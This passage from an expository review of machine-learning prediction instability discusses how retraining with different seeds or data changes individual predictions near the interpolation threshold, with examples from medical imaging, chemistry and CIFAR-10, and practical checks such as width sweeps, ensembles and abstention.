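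Lockfisch and colleagues treat nearly all the copies as equally good because the confidence intervals for their accuracies overlapped. But the ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so those intervals were wide, and accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points between copies of one network. They also ran a test that compares two copies image by image, which, for one network on abdominal CT scans, distinguished the best copy from 88% of the others. Picking the best of 50 copies exaggerates such differences, but some of the disagreement between copies may still come from some being genuinely worse.

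They then compared two sizes of one architecture, EfficientNetB0 with 5.3 million parameters and EfficientNetB4 with 19.5 million. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of test images on which all 50 copies agreed:

| Dataset | Accuracy, B0 | Accuracy, B4 | Change in unanimous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
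| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 |

Agreement clearly improved only where accuracy also improved, and even there predictions for some images became less stable. With the larger network, predictions became unanimous on 34 breast ultrasound images but stopped being unanimous on 14 others.

These results seem to contradict Black and colleagues, who argue that a more complex decision boundary has more places where it can shift between runs. The width sweep suggests that both could be right, if extra capacity adds instability up to the threshold and removes it afterwards. But Lockfisch and colleagues didn't locate the threshold. They call their networks overparameterized because they have more parameters than training examples, which isn't enough to show which side of the threshold a deep network is on.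 They also trained the X-ray networks for one pass through the data and most of the others for five, so some may still have been far from fitting their labels.

The patient-risk study by Miller and Blume doesn't locate the threshold either, but one of its models shows why varying the seed isn't a sufficient test. Logistic regression gave identical predictions for every seed, with or without polynomial features. But with new sets of 500 patients, the polynomial version's risk estimates for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50% typically ranged over 41 percentage points, slightly more than the smaller neural network's.

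In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured the effect of new training data by training small neural networks on nine chemistry datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. For each dataset they drew ten bootstrap samples, picking examples at random with replacement until each sample was as large as the original. On average, two networks trained on different samples differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases. Disagreement also differed between classes, which these averages don't show. In a dataset about which drugs a particular enzyme acts on, networks disagreed on 25% of the drugs it does act on, which were the minority, and 8% of the rest.

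Averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample with different seeds changed the disagreement by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine datasets. Averaging five networks trained on different bootstrap samples cut the disagreement by 40% to 54% on every dataset.

This suggests that most of these networks were not near the threshold. In the random-feature model, the variance terms that grow without limit there all involve the seed, so averaging five seeds should have helped a lot. Prastalo and Jablonka also trained on between 200 and 968 examples from one dataset, which could have taken the network through a threshold, but disagreement stayed between about 15% and 20% with no clear peak. Neither result is conclusive, because Prastalo and Jablonka weren't looking for the threshold and the random-feature calculation concerns squared error rather than labels.

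A more reassuring result concerns prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines when the choice among nearly optimal models makes these intervals much wider. This depends on the tolerance, which is how much worse than the best model a competitor may be. For ridge regression with normally distributed features, the paper proves that the effect on the intervals changes sharply at a critical tolerance of order σ²/p, where p is the number of features and σ² is the noise variance.

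If a competing model's weights differ from the best ones by a vector of squared length ε, its predictions differ from the best model's by ε in mean square. With p features, a typical input has length √p, so the predictions there can differ by up to about √(εp). This equals the noise level σ when ε = σ²/p. With 100 features and σ = 1, a model only 0.01 worse in mean squared error can therefore differ from the best model at a typical input by about as much as the noise.

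On six standard tabular datasets, the usual tolerances were below the critical level, so multiplicity didn't noticeably widen the intervals. The transition at that level depends on tolerance rather than capacity, so it isn't the interpolation threshold. Intervals for noisy outcomes are already wide, and small differences between models can still move a person across a decision threshold without widening them much.

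### Whether variation between runs is harmless

In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) argues that variation between training runs is "harmless and inevitable". He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. But he estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

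The difference arises because errors on different photographs are almost independent, so a run that does well on some is hardly more likely to do well on others. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half averaged only 0.02 points better than usual on the other. Choosing the seed with the highest test accuracy is therefore nearly useless for a network like this one.

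The argument is sound for average accuracy, but accuracy can be steady even when individual predictions are very unstable. If each of 10,000 test photographs had an independent 50% chance of being labeled correctly, test accuracy would still have a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. Jordan's data include one photograph that 36.2% of runs label correctly. If two runs were chosen at random, exactly one would be right 46% of the time, so if the photograph were a medical scan, the diagnosis would depend largely on the random seed.

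The disagreement between runs is calibrated. For example, among photographs that about 36% of runs label "cat", about 36% are cats. The split between runs therefore measures how uncertain the answer is, but someone who trains only one network doesn't see it.

This property also implies that two runs should disagree about as often as one run is wrong. Somepalli and colleagues' figures mostly fit this. Two ResNet-18s disagreed on 4.0% of test photographs and had an error rate of 4.7%, and for the MLP-Mixer the figures were 17.4% and 18.0%. But for the vision transformer, disagreement was only 13.1% and the error rate was 24.5%, so disagreement would be a poor guide to its uncertainty.

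Jordan later changed the title to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* and removed the abstract's claim that variance is "less of a practical issue than previously thought". The final version describes exceptions in which even average accuracy varies. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. He didn't vary the network's width, so his results don't show how steady average accuracy is near the threshold.

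### Practical models that may be near the threshold

Most large models are probably far from the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* even calls double descent an edge case that poses no significant practical challenge.

Recent experiments on simple image datasets support this, since the threshold occurs in networks smaller than most people would choose. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) finds that ten or fewer hidden neurons are enough to fit its MNIST training sets exactly. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), the test error of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 peaks at 8 channels. On 10,000 MNIST digits, test accuracy rises from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% in a much larger network.

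The risk is greater when labels are noisy and a constraint such as a phone's memory limits the model's size, or when the training set grows while the model stays the same size. The clearest case is an unpenalized regression with nearly as many features as examples.

It is harder to tell whether a language model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples is near the threshold or well past it. Even though the model has far more parameters than examples, fine-tuning often lasts only a few passes, and some methods train only a small set of added weights. The effective model complexity of the training procedure could therefore be close to the number of examples, especially if training stops while the model is memorizing its last few noisy labels. Testing this conjecture would require measuring disagreement while varying the number of trainable weights or training steps.

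Fine-tuned language models can be unstable, but the interpolation threshold is not always the cause. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. After accounting for the chance effects of a finite test set, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. If the models were past the threshold, extra capacity should have made the larger one steadier. Earlier work that Jordan cites suggests raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate to reduce the instability, so the cause may be the optimization.

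Little direct evidence exists on how often deployed models are near the threshold. None of the studies of medical images, patient risk, molecules or prediction intervals described above tracked individual predictions as model capacity increased past the threshold. They show that equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same case, but not how much of this disagreement the threshold causes.

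### Checking a model before use

Since no parameter count gives a deep network's threshold, a developer has to find it by experiment. One way is to train the model at several widths, such as a quarter, half, twice and four times the planned one, with at least two seeds at each. The developer should record training error on the labels as given, error on held-out data, and disagreement between seeds. A model is probably near the threshold if its training error is at most a few percent and disagreement is lower in both the narrower and wider models. A peak in held-out error would be further evidence, but its absence doesn't rule out instability, as the clean-label sweep showed. If the model comes in only one size, the developer can vary the training time or the amount of data instead.

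The next step is to retrain the planned model several times with different seeds on the same data, and then several times on different data. The two results should be kept separate because they require different remedies.

Bootstrap samples are a convenient source of different data, but they can move a model relative to the threshold because each contains, on average, only about 63% of the distinct examples in the original. Least squares with 100 features is exactly at the threshold on 100 examples, but well past it on a bootstrap sample with 63 distinct examples. By the earlier formulas, its variance drops from infinity to about 1.75 times the noise variance, so the check would miss the instability. The reverse happens with 63 features, where the model is fairly steady on the full data but near the threshold on a bootstrap sample.

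Drawing a fresh, full-size sample for each run avoids this problem if there is enough data. Otherwise, the developer could leave out a different 5% of the examples in each run. This keeps the model close to its real position relative to the interpolation threshold but understates the sampling variance, because the training sets overlap heavily.

A small number of runs will also miss some unstable cases. If 10% of runs would give a person a different decision, ten runs still have a 35% chance of all giving the usual one. With 50 runs, the chance falls to 0.5%. In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) make the general point that any finite set of models underestimates predictive multiplicity.

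One proposed way to get many models is to switch off random parts of a single trained network and keep the variants whose loss stays low. This was 20 to 5,000 times faster than methods such as retraining. But all the variants come from one training run, so they may be a poor substitute for models trained from separate seeds near the threshold, where boundaries can differ quite a lot between runs.

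A suitable measure for each person is Miller and Blume's decision flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that give that person different decisions. The developer should examine it by class and by group as well as on average, and look closely at people near the decision threshold. An unstable score may matter less if a human makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) offers a way to test this, with a field experiment in college admissions that randomly assigned which of two equally accurate models produced the scores a reviewer saw.

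The remedy depends on what the check finds. If the model is near the threshold, the developer can make it wider or penalize large weights, then repeat the check. If runs with different seeds disagree, averaging several of them should help. If new data cause most of the disagreement, as in the chemistry experiments, each run in the average needs a different training sample. When a simpler model is equally accurate and more stable, Miller and Blume recommend choosing it.

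### Abstaining when models disagree

Another remedy is to withhold a prediction when models disagree and send the case to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten networks that gave an answer only if all members agreed. For most datasets and architectures, two such groups agreed with each other more often than two single networks did, and a larger share of their answers were correct. However, the groups gave no answer for some images.

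The comparison counted only images that both groups answered, so it left out cases where one group answers and the other abstains. If each network has an independent 10% chance of dissenting from the usual answer on an image, a group of five is unanimous 59% of the time, and its unanimous answer is almost always the usual one. But there is a 48% chance that exactly one of two such groups abstains, so the seeds still determine whether a doctor reviews the image.

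Reviewing a fixed share of cases makes the workload predictable. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test cases by how much the predictions of retrained models differed. With all ten models, reviewing the top 30% would cover 58% to 100% of the prediction changes, depending on the dataset. With the original model and one extra retraining, it would cover 48% to 83%. Their detailed results don't support their summary, which gives the 58% to 100% range for a single extra retraining. Ranking cases by a single model's own uncertainty worked less well.

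### What agreement cannot certify

Models can all agree and still be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that whole groups of networks misclassified in the same way, and no rule based on disagreement can flag these images. Wide networks trained on the same wrong labels can also repeat those errors in every run. The developer therefore also needs independently checked labels.

Developers can also increase agreement in ways that reduce accuracy. In the extreme, a model that rejects every loan agrees with all its copies. Prastalo and Jablonka trained pairs of networks on different bootstrap samples and penalized them for disagreeing, which cut disagreement on one chemistry dataset from 16.1% to 5.7%. When they used the same penalty strength with a pretrained network on bird photographs, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points. A weaker penalty avoided this drop and still reduced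 disagreement.

Agreement also applies only to the kinds of input and changes in training that the developer tested. Networks that agree on scans from one hospital may disagree on scans from another, or share an error that never appeared in the original test set. A developer who changes only the seed doesn't test other choices, such as which features to include. A different but equally reasonable choice of features might have led every copy to a different decision.
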